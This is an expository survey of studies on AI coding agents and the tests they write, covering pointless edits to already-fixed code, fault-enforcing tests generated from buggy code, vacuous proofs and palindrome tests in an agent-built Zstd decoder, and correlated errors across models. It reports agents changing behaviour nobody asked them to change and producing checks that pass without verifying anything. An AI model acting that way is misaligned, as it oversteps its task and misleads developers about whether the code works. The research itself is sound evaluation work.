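An unneeded guard can do harm. The nightly job loads the log, prunes it and saves the result. If a storage fault makes the load return `None`, the version without the guard crashes and leaves the log unchanged, but the guarded version returns an empty list, which the job saves over the real log.

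Goel and colleagues measured unneeded code by splitting each patch into blocks, removing one block at a time, and rerunning the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks could be removed without making a test fail, compared with about 14% for patches by the projects' own developers. But the tests don't check everything that matters, so the researchers also had a model write scripts to compare the code's behaviour with and without each block against that of the developers' version. When they counted a block as needed if it reproduced the developers' behaviour, the unneeded share fell to 7.5% for agents and 3% for developers. Agents now had the larger share, although a standard based on the developers' patches naturally favours developers.

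Only 11% of the blocks that had seemed unneeded had no effect in the scripts. For 45%, the developers' version behaved like the agent's patch with the block removed, which suggests that the agent had changed behaviour nobody asked it to change.

Tests can make unneeded code hard to remove. In patches that contained unneeded code and also edited tests, 38% of the test edits referred to names found only in the unneeded code. Goel and colleagues then simulated a cleanup that removes any block the agent's tests don't require. The tests prevented the removal of 617 of the 2,717 unneeded blocks (23%).

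The opposite error, removing needed code, was also common. When the researchers ran a cleanup using both the agent's tests and the project's regression tests, it removed two-thirds of the unneeded blocks, but more than half of what it removed was needed. After the cleanup, about 11% of the patches no longer solved their task. Most of the wrongly removed code implemented behaviour that no available test exercised. Whether a test depends on code is therefore a poor guide to whether the code is needed.

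### Agents given nothing to fix

The clearest evidence on pointless changes comes from giving agents problems that are already solved. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FixedBench from 200 SWE-bench Verified issues. For each issue, they applied the developers' fix, then gave the agent the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could still edit tests, comments and documentation.

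Across five models from early 2026, agents made unneeded code changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The wording of the task mattered a great deal, as these shares of correct abstentions show:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

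Asking agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instruction also allowed them to stop. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent recognised that the bug was gone in roughly 80% of runs under each of the last two instructions, but it made fewer edits when it was allowed to make none.

The instruction that allowed agents to stop also reduced edits when the code did need more work. In a variant with 150 incomplete or incorrect fixes, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in only 29% of cases when it saw just the bug report, and in 19% with the added instruction. So the instruction seems to have made agents less likely to edit in general, without making them much better at identifying when an edit was necessary.

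Gloaguen and colleagues also tried leaving a correct test for the fixed bug in the repository, where an agent could run it and see it pass. Abstention rose to 73% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70% for GPT-5.4 mini, so both models still made unneeded edits in more than a quarter of cases.

The fail-before, pass-after rule should help here, because a faithful test of the reported bug passes before the agent changes anything. But an agent can get around this without meaning to by fixing something else. Among the Sonnet 4.6 runs that ended in unneeded edits, 87% included a fix for a similar problem that wasn't the reported one. The agent may well be able to write a test for that problem that fails first and passes later. (A language model classified these runs, and it agreed only imperfectly with human labels.)

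Agents also make unnecessary edits to documentation. *DoGBench* (2026) gave agents 117 cases in which they had to decide whether the user documentation needed an edit, and in 35 of them it didn't. Depending on the agent, they left the documentation alone in 29% to 86% of those 35 cases. GPT-5.5 was the best at making edits when they were needed, at 96%, but it also made unnecessary edits most often. Extra text makes useful guidance harder to find, and maintainers have to review and translate it.

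### What the measures do establish

Coverage reliably identifies code that no test runs, where a suite can't find faults. Researchers have long disputed whether high coverage means a good suite. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 suites by sampling the existing tests of five large Java programs. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and kill more mutants, but among suites of equal size, the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed was only low to moderate. They recommended using coverage to find under-tested code, not as a target.

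Zhao and colleagues revisited the question with over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. When the models worked from the fixed code, coverage and mutation score were useful for comparing how well different models' tests caught real bugs, and suite size explained little of this. When the models worked from the buggy code, coverage was no longer a reliable sign of how well the tests caught bugs. A high mutation score therefore means that the tests closely match the code's current behaviour, whether or not it is right.

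In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied the case where models write both the code and the tests. They say a test *triggers* a fault when its input makes the faulty program give a different output from the correct one, and *detects* the fault when the test also fails. Test A triggers the fault in the backwards `prune` but doesn't detect it.

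They had five models generate 233,300 Python programs and found 73,785 faulty ones. Many of the faults were easy to find, so they kept only those that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered, and at most one per model and task, which left 6,066. From a pool of generated tests they then drew small suites that matched the whole pool's line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. The results were similar for all three measures:

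| Measure the suite matched | Faults triggered |
|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

The suites detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. The faults were deliberately hard, so these rates would be too pessimistic for model-written code in general. In about a third of cases, the suite contained an input that triggered the fault, but the test nearly always accepted the wrong output. Rewriting the expected values from the task description, with the faulty code hidden, raised detection from 1% to 28.6% in the best case, but the average gain was much smaller.

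Mutation score means more when the mutants come from a program people have reason to trust. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) contains 165 open-source command-line applications, each with a detailed specification, a reference implementation and an average of 74 mutants, each violating a single requirement. The agent must write a complete test suite from the specification alone. Tests that fail on the reference implementation don't count towards the score, so a test expecting the backwards `prune`'s output would not count.

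The same models also wrote implementations from the same specifications, which the researchers checked against the reference tests:

| Model | Mutants its tests killed | Its tests that passed on the reference | Reference tests its own implementation passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
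| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, the implementations passed 82% of the reference tests, while even the best suites missed nearly half of the mutants. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the misses, since 88% of the generated tests were valid. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the reference program made more of its tests valid but raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

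The suites more often lacked an input that would expose the mutant or a strict enough check. One mutant of a code-search tool ignored every file after the first, and Sol's tests gave it only one file. Another produced a completion script for the wrong command shell. Opus 5's test requested that script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned the right commands, so the wrong script passed.

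TestSuiteBench has its own limits. Its reference implementations may contain bugs that carry over into the specifications and tests, and its single-requirement mutants may not resemble the faults that occur in practice. The specifications are also unusually thorough, with a median length of over 5,000 words. When Egashira and colleagues replaced them with the developers' own documentation for 30 applications, Sol's mutation score fell from 25.5% to 4%.

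## Experiments on generated tests for faulty code

The agents in TestSuiteBench wrote their tests from a detailed specification. Many test generators instead work from code that may be wrong. To study this, researchers take code with a known fault, have a model write tests for it, and run the tests on the faulty and corrected versions. Since 2024 they have done this with student exercises, real bugs from Java projects and faults injected into large Python libraries. The reported share of fault-enforcing results ranges from about 4% to 68%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies count.

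### Judging an expected value

In *Do LLMs generate test oracles that capture the actual or the expected program behaviour?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Java methods, each with a test and an assertion, from 24 open-source projects and asked whether each assertion was correct. When the method was correct, the model accepted 41% to 46% of the correct assertions, depending on how much context the prompt included. When the method contained a small injected fault, the model accepted 32% to 37% of them. The researchers concluded that the model tended to follow what the code did rather than what it was meant to do.

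The model rejected 51% to 62% of wrong assertions when the code was correct and 80% to 84% when it was faulty. It also rejected more correct assertions when the code was faulty, so a general tendency to answer "incorrect" could explain part of the drop in accuracy on those. Even with correct code, the model did little better than chance.

Names had a clearer effect. Replacing the test and variable names in developer-written tests with meaningless ones cut the model's accuracy from 44% to 28% when the prompt contained only the method and the test. A name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` includes part of the intended behavior, and the model evidently used that information.

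Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, gave two models a test input known to trigger each of 36 real Java bugs and asked only for the assertions. The models wrote assertions that exposed the bug in 40% to 54% of attempts, and did best when they could see the whole class. Those rates are high for this kind of experiment, partly because the researchers supplied the right input. The names in the test may also have helped. In one example, the test adds an attribute called `invalidAttribute` to a list of safe attributes, and the missing assertion has to check that a copy of the list doesn't treat that attribute as safe.

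### How faulty code affects the tests

A 2026 follow-up by Konstantinou and colleagues used faults from code that models had written. Five models each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python exercises. The researchers discarded solutions that failed more than half of the reference tests, since those faults were too easy to find, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. They then had the models write tests and let them fix only compilation errors, so a test that failed on the faulty code could stay in the suite.

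Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. When the prompt included the code, removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points on average.

Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when asked to question and correct its own suites, but the larger suites detected fewer faults. Suites written from the description often triggered the fewest faults but still detected the most, which suggests that their advantage lay in their expected values.

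In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) made the most direct measurement of the effect on real bugs. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs with their fixes, and had 11 models write tests twice, once from the buggy method and once from the fixed one. They ran all the tests on both versions and didn't require any of them to pass.

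| Code in the prompt | Fault-enforcing tests | Fault-revealing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The two rows differ only in whether the code in the prompt contains the bug. With the bug, fault-enforcing tests were about eight times as common and fault-revealing tests about a third as common. The second row shows how much the bug worsens the generated tests, but it isn't an achievable target, because a developer who had the fixed code wouldn't need a test to find the bug.

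Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the buggy code makes a fault-enforcing test more probable as a piece of text. For a test *T* made of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub> and so on (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and code *C* in the prompt, they computed the average log probability per token:

*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log P(*t<sub>i</sub>* | *C*, *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

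A score closer to zero means that the model assigns the test a higher probability. With DeepSeek-V3 as the scoring model, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 given the buggy code and −1.31 given the fixed code. Fault-revealing tests showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 given the buggy code and −1.23 given the fixed code. These gaps apply to every token, so over a test of 100 tokens, a gap of 0.10 makes the whole text about *e*<sup>10</sup>, or 22,000, times more probable. Two other scoring models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 scored only tests that other companies' models had written, so the result doesn't come from a model assigning higher probability to its own style.

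The models that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from buggy code (*r* = 0.90). This correlation is inflated because some models write more tests of every kind, but it was still 0.72 when calculated from shares instead of counts. Models that reason at length before answering wrote fault-enforcing tests 4.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the others. One possible reason is that a model has to work out what the buggy code does before it can assert that behaviour accurately.

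Returning error messages to the models for three rounds made the tests worse. Among tests generated from buggy code, each model gained on average about 32 fault-enforcing tests but only 18 fault-revealing ones.

### Discarding the tests that fail

Test generators such as CoverAgent and CoverUp keep only tests that pass. Mathews and Nagappan measured the effect of this rule using 287 faulty programs written by students in an introductory Python course. They ran each finished suite on the student's program and on a reference solution. GitHub Copilot, which didn't filter its tests, produced suites that revealed the bug for 67.6% of the programs and enforced it for 4.2%. CoverAgent and CoverUp couldn't produce a suite that revealed the bug. Among their finished suites, 59.6% of CoverAgent's and 68.1% of CoverUp's enforced the bug, and the rest were weak.

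Copilot differs from the other two tools in more than its lack of a filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The rejected tests are better evidence. CoverAgent generated and discarded 470 tests that revealed a bug, and CoverUp discarded 400, which made up 63% of all the tests it rejected. The model had often generated the right expected value, but the tool discarded the test because the program's output didn't match.

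### Faults injected into real pull requests

Student exercises are short, and nobody maintains their tests for years. Charoosaei and colleagues ran a similar experiment on three large Python projects, then followed the tests through later changes. They used 145 merged pull requests (sets of changes that a project's maintainers have accepted): 50 from SciPy, a scientific computing library; 50 from Qiskit, IBM's quantum computing framework; and 45 from pandas, a data analysis library.

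For each pull request, the researchers treated the merged code as correct and made copies with one small error each, such as a different comparison sign or constant. Each copy stood for a pull request in which the developer had made a mistake. They injected 60,780 faults, most of which never reached the test generator:

| Faults remaining | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 21,240 | 19,534 | 20,006 |
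| Testable with the project's own suite | 20,544 | 18,150 | 17,471 |
| Missed by that suite | 8,512 | 8,344 | 14,679 |
| Detected by a model that saw both versions | 3,483 | 3,446 | 10,609 |
| Given a generated test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

The researchers discarded faults that the project's own tests caught, because they assumed maintainers wouldn't have merged them. Some of the remaining edits probably didn't change the function's observable behavior. To exclude those, the researchers showed a model the correct and edited versions of each function, and kept the fault only if the model could write, within eight attempts, a test that distinguished the two.

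Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each remaining fault. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the differences between them, but never the correct version. Its task was to cover the changed lines, and it had up to six turns to revise the test until it passed on the faulty code. An ordinary tool would discard a test that still failed at that point. The researchers kept the last attempt that covered the right lines, which is why their results include fault-revealing and invalid tests at all:

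| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

There were 3.5 to 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. Each project's share of fault-enforcing tests is uncertain because a few pull requests account for many of them (SciPy's 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%). But the difference between the two classes is clear in all three projects, and 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one fault that a generated test enforced.

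An ordinary tool would have kept only the passing tests. Among those, the fault-enforcing share rises to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend reporting failing tests to the developer instead of discarding them. However, their data contained six to eight invalid tests for every fault-revealing one, so a developer who investigated every failure would usually find that the test was wrong.

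#### An inverted check in SciPy

In SciPy pull request 20284, the injected fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, a routine that searches for the best values of some parameters. This sketch, with invented names, shows how such a fault works:

```python
# correct
def fit(data, optimizer=None):
    if optimizer is None:
        optimizer = default_optimizer
    return optimizer(data)

# faulty
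def fit(data, optimizer=None):
    if optimizer is not None:
        optimizer = default_optimizer
    return optimizer(data)
```

Most users would call `fit(data)` and leave the choice of optimizer to the library. In the correct version, the check fills in the default when no optimizer is given. In the faulty version, the optimizer stays `None`, and Python raises an error when the last line calls it. If a user does supply an optimizer, the faulty version replaces it with the default without warning.

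The generated test in the SciPy case asserted that the default call raises an error. In the sketch, it would look like this:

```python
def test_fit_without_optimizer():
    with pytest.raises(TypeError):
        fit(data)
```

This test passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody corrects the check. It also looks reasonable, because good suites do test that functions reject bad input. To spot the mistake, a reviewer would have to know that leaving out the optimizer is allowed. The default value in the function's first line strongly suggests that it is, since a default that always causes a crash would have little point.

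The revision loop may encourage tests that expect an error. If a model writes an ordinary call and the call crashes, expecting the crash is an easy way to make the test pass. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Even excluding all tests that expected an error, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

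#### Persistence through later changes

Charoosaei and colleagues next asked whether ordinary development would get rid of these tests. They put each enforced fault back into the project as it stood after each later pull request in their sample (up to 49) and reran the test that enforced it. At the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. In nearly all the other cases, developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Generated tests began to detect the fault in only 7 of 2,480 cases.

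Tests by the projects' developers did better, but only slightly in two of the projects. They eventually caught the fault in 36% of cases for SciPy, 6% for Qiskit and 8% for pandas.

The researchers also added faulty changes to the code one at a time, each with its test, until some versions contained more than 20 faults. Other faults almost never interfered with a fault-enforcing test, and at the end the tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the injected faults.

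The simulation shows that later changes seldom remove a fault-enforcing test by accident. It does not measure how long such a test would survive after somebody noticed the fault, because the real projects never contained the injected faults, so no user reported them and no developer looked for them. The test's survival would then depend on whether the person who noticed the fault trusted the test.

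The fault-revealing share is probably too high for real mistakes. All the faults were artificial, and when the researchers inspected the fault-revealing tests, many involved obvious, unrealistic faults. The researchers also kept only faults that a model could detect when it saw both versions of the code. They tested only one small model, and they suspect that stronger models might do worse because such models follow the code and the instructions more faithfully. The correlation in Zhao and colleagues' data gives this some support, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

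The instruction to revise a test until it passes is a bigger complication, because a test that passes on the faulty code can only be weak or fault-enforcing. The experiment therefore can't show how many fault-enforcing tests came from seeing faulty code and how many from this instruction.

### Why the rates differ

Side by side, the studies of generated tests seem to disagree wildly:

| Study | Faulty code | Unit counted | Did tests have to pass? | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
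|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathews and Nagappan, Copilot | student programs | suite | no | 4.2% | 67.6% |
| Mathews and Nagappan, CoverAgent | student programs | suite | yes | 59.6% | none possible |
| Mathews and Nagappan, CoverUp | student programs | suite | yes | 68.1% | none possible |
| Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026 | models' own solutions | fault | no | not reported | about 14% |
| Zhao and colleagues | real Java bugs | test | no | 3.8% | 3.0% |
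| Charoosaei and colleagues | injected faults | test | revised towards passing | 8.4% to 16.9% | 2.4% to 4.8% |

Whether a study counts single tests or whole suites makes a large difference by itself. In Zhao and colleagues' study, models wrote about 11 tests per method. Only 3.8% of the tests enforced the bug, but on average about 20% of the methods received at least one test that did. A developer who adopts a whole suite should care more about the 20%, because one bad test is enough to make a correct repair fail. Mathews and Nagappan's figures are for whole suites, so they should be higher than if they counted single tests.

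CoverUp's 68.1% counts only the 91 programs for which it finished a suite. It stopped without finishing one for the other 196. Across all the programs, CoverUp produced a fault-enforcing suite for 22% and CoverAgent for 59.6%, which reverses the order of the two tools.

The kind of fault also affects the results. Mathews and Nagappan's students were solving small, self-contained exercises, where a model can often guess the intended behaviour. Real bugs in mature Java libraries tend to be wrong only for unusual inputs, so most tests never trigger them. In Charoosaei and colleagues' experiment, the model's tests targeted the lines changed by the pull request, while the injected fault could be elsewhere in the same function or in a neighbouring one. This mismatch probably explains some of the many weak tests.

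An earlier measure of misguidance counted every test that passed on buggy code, so it wrongly included weak tests that merely missed the bug. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to their own data, about 94% of the tests it counted also passed on the fixed code, which showed that they were weak but asserted nothing false.

Averaging these percentages, or quoting one as the rate for generated tests in general, would therefore be a mistake. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. With the same methods and models, buggy code in the prompt led to more fault-enforcing tests than fixed code did. Tests written from faulty code also detected fewer faults than tests written from the task description, when the faults and models were the same.

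### Agents implementing a whole format

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the faulty code and then asked for tests. Luu instead let agents write a large program and its tests together, and scored the program. The agents had to implement Zstd, a compression format with a published specification, in Rust. They used GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort.

Luu compared 26 prompts, most of which differed only in a short instruction such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use Lean 4", and four *skills*, which are files of instructions that an agent can load. Each condition had 160 runs, or about 4,800 in total. The score was the share of runs in which the program passed every test in a suite hidden from the agents. The experiment therefore measures how often the programs were right, not the rate of fault-enforcing tests.

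No instruction helped dramatically, and agents without any testing instruction scored well above average. Agents told to "make no mistakes", an instruction Luu included as a joke, scored slightly higher. Luu attributed that to chance and warned against reading much into the exact ranking. The agents' behavior in each condition is more informative than their scores.

#### Tests that couldn't fail, and tests that were wrong

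Some data in a Zstd file has to be read in the opposite order from how it was written. Agents often forgot to reverse it, then tested the code on a palindrome. Suppose the correct output is the reverse of the input. A test on the bits 1, 1, 0 fails if the code omits the reversal, because the correct output is 0, 1, 1, but a test on 1, 0, 1 passes either way.

In a skill of Luu's own, Luu told agents to think of likely mistakes before coding and to prefer asymmetric examples that would expose them. In one run, the agent identified the reversal as risky, worked out the correct behaviour separately and audited its code. It still tested the reversal on a palindrome, and the faulty program passed.

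A similar problem affected tests of the *jump table*, which a Zstd decoder uses to find where each of four compressed streams begins. Some agents tested it with four identical streams, so a decoder could read the wrong stream and still return the right data. Agents told to use the proof tool Verus tested the jump table in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as agents with no testing instruction. But the Verus agents' tests were more likely to use easy inputs or expect wrong results, and their programs failed the hidden test of this feature more often.

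Tests with wrong expected values also appeared outside the Verus condition. When Luu told agents to use Rust's built-in test framework, they wrote twice as many tests at medium effort and 25% more at the highest effort. Their programs were correct no more often, and the share of runs with tests that asserted wrong behaviour hardly changed.

#### Test-driven development

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. Agents told to work this way scored below average, both here and in a separate experiment with the email protocol IMAP. They wrote twice as many tests as agents without the instruction. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before writing any substantial code, compared with none of the 160 runs without the instruction. But few agents worked in small steps, and many tests covered only easy cases, such as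 the four identical streams.

Luu quotes one explanation from Yossi Kreinin, that a programmer knows less about which cases will be difficult before writing the code, so early tests tend to miss them. Luu had predicted the poor result but wasn't confident about the cause, since agents using Verus wrote similarly bad tests without working test-first.

This result is compatible with that of Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that tests written from the task description detected more faults. Their models wrote those tests in a fresh conversation, and the researchers measured only the tests. Luu's agents were scored on the program, which they wrote in the same run as the tests, so an early misunderstanding could affect both.

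#### Proof tools

Eight of the conditions named a *formal* tool, which checks mathematical statements about a program or a simplified model of it. Another told agents to use *SMT solvers*, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Verus can prove that Rust code meets a written contract, which lists what the code may assume ("requires") and what it must guarantee ("ensures"). The agents used it to prove statements about abstract quantities rather than about their Zstd code. They proved, for example, that a valid position stays within bounds, but the bugs were elsewhere.

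Some of the contracts were empty. One assumed that three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* were all greater than zero and no larger than a limit *w*, and guaranteed the same three facts in a different order:

(0 < *a* ≤ *w*) ∧ (0 < *b* ≤ *w*) ∧ (0 < *c* ≤ *w*) ⇒ (0 < *c* ≤ *w*) ∧ (0 < *a* ≤ *w*) ∧ (0 < *b* ≤ *w*)

This has the form *A* ⇒ *A*, which is true for any *A*. Verus correctly accepts the proof, but the proof would also hold if the Zstd program did nothing.

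Agents using Lean 4, an interactive theorem prover, mostly proved facts about arithmetic and also avoided the parts likely to contain bugs. With SMT solvers they came closer. One step in Zstd combines two bytes:

correct: `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`

common mistake: `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) | 0x7F00`

The second version replaces an addition with a bitwise "or", which gives the same answer only when the two numbers have no 1s in the same binary place. If both bytes are 0, both versions give 32,512. If `byte2` is 1, the correct answer is 32,768, but the second version still gives 32,512. Agents proved properties related to this calculation and then wrote the second version in their code anyway.

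Several tools check a model of the program, and the model can be wrong. The modelling tool Alloy found a counterexample in which an 8-bit number overflowed, so the agent added a safeguard to its Rust code. But the Rust code used 64-bit numbers that couldn't overflow there, so the safeguard only made it more complicated. With TLA+, a modelling language, agents built a model in 159 of 160 runs. They sometimes found errors in the model, but Luu found no case where this changed the Rust code.

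The best example came from Kani, which can check Rust code directly. In one of 160 runs, it found a significant bug, and the agent fixed it.

Luu's experiment shows that telling an agent to use a proof tool can produce valid proofs without making the program any more likely to be correct. The results are not evidence that the tools are ineffective, because the agents had little more than a tool's name and documentation, and they relied mainly on ordinary tests in every formal condition. Luu also looked at only one main task and one model, and had limited experience with some of the tools.

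#### Checking the same work twice

Luu also asked some agents to use *differential testing*, which runs two implementations on the same input and compares the results. Agents did some form of this in 135 of 160 runs, but none built two complete implementations. Where the method might have caught a bug, they usually wrote the same logic twice, with the same bug in both versions.

Audits had a similar weakness. When Luu told agents to audit their finished code, 152 of 160 did, and 151 reported a problem and changed something. But they often repeated in the audit the mistake they had made in the code. The 42 runs in which the agent gave the audit to a separate agent scored worse than the rest, although agents may have done this mainly when the work was already going badly.

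## Whether an independent author of the tests helps

An agent that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests. How well this works depends on what the two authors have in common, which can be a lot even if they never communicate.

### Degrees of independence

The tests for `prune` could come from the same model in a new conversation, from an author who never sees the code, from a different company's model, or from a person. Each change removes some sources of shared error and leaves others:

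| Change | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | a misreading in the first agent's notes or reasoning | a misreading picked up from the code, or expected values copied from its output |
| No sight of the code | copying from the code | a misreading that the model tends to make |
| Different model | habits peculiar to one model | habits that models share, perhaps from similar training data |
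| Different person | habits that only models have | mistakes that the request or the problem itself invites |

None of these changes helps if the agent that wrote the code can edit the new tests until they pass. Sion and April therefore hide the verifier's tests from the builder. The builder sees only the failing input, what the program did and which requirement it violated. They also recommend that the builder not start, configure or stop the verifier, and that nobody reward the verifier for a passing run.

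An ambiguous request can mislead every reader in the same way. Suppose the user had written "keep the last 7 days of the log" on day 10. Most people would probably count day 10 as one of the seven and keep days 4 to 10. If the user meant the seven full days before day 10, day 3 should stay too. A second agent, another company's model and a colleague could all choose the first reading, and their agreement would show only how most people read the request.

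### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The usual reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. Some advocates also used agreement in place of a test oracle, treating an output as correct if two versions produced it.

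*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data, computed 241 true-or-false results, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

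The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If version *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, independence gives this probability that two or more versions fail on the same test:

*P*<sub>more</sub> = 1 − Π<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* Π<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub>(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)

With the observed failure rates, that comes to about 126 tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight versions failed at once.

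Some pairs shared many more failures than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If they had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). In fact, version 20 failed on all 323 of the tests that version 8 failed. When two programs get the same true-or-false result wrong, they give the same answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

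The same arithmetic applies to an author and a checker. Suppose each misreads a request with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. Then:

P(both err) = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 10%:

| Correlation | Both err | Share of the author's errors where the checker is right |
|---|---|---|
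| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlation increases the rate of double errors by a larger factor when errors are rare. At *p* = 10%, a correlation of 0.5 makes double errors 5.5 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At *p* = 1%, it makes them about 50 times as common.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that put three points on a line. Knight and Leveson suspected that programs shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because testing tends to remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. They didn't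 blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not say that N-version programming never works. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed in the main run. Two or more programs still failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

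The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. If the given radius is 8, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit. A test author who made the same mistake would expect the same wrong answer.

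Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority result from every possible group of three programs, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removes a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three make the same mistake, the majority result is wrong.

### Mistakes that language models share

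Several recent measurements suggest that switching to another company's model gives less independence than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

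Some wrong answers attract almost everybody, so two models can share many errors without being especially alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how attractive each question's wrong answers were. After this correction, shared errors were still more common than expected across 38 models and ten benchmarks, but they were about half as common among the pairs whose writing differed most in its sequential patterns, as measured by a file-compression method. Differences in meaning had almost no relationship with shared errors.

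But the uncorrected rate also matters when choosing who writes the tests. If a request has one very tempting misreading and two models both adopt it, the harm to the user is the same whether the models share a quirk or would each have made the mistake anyway.

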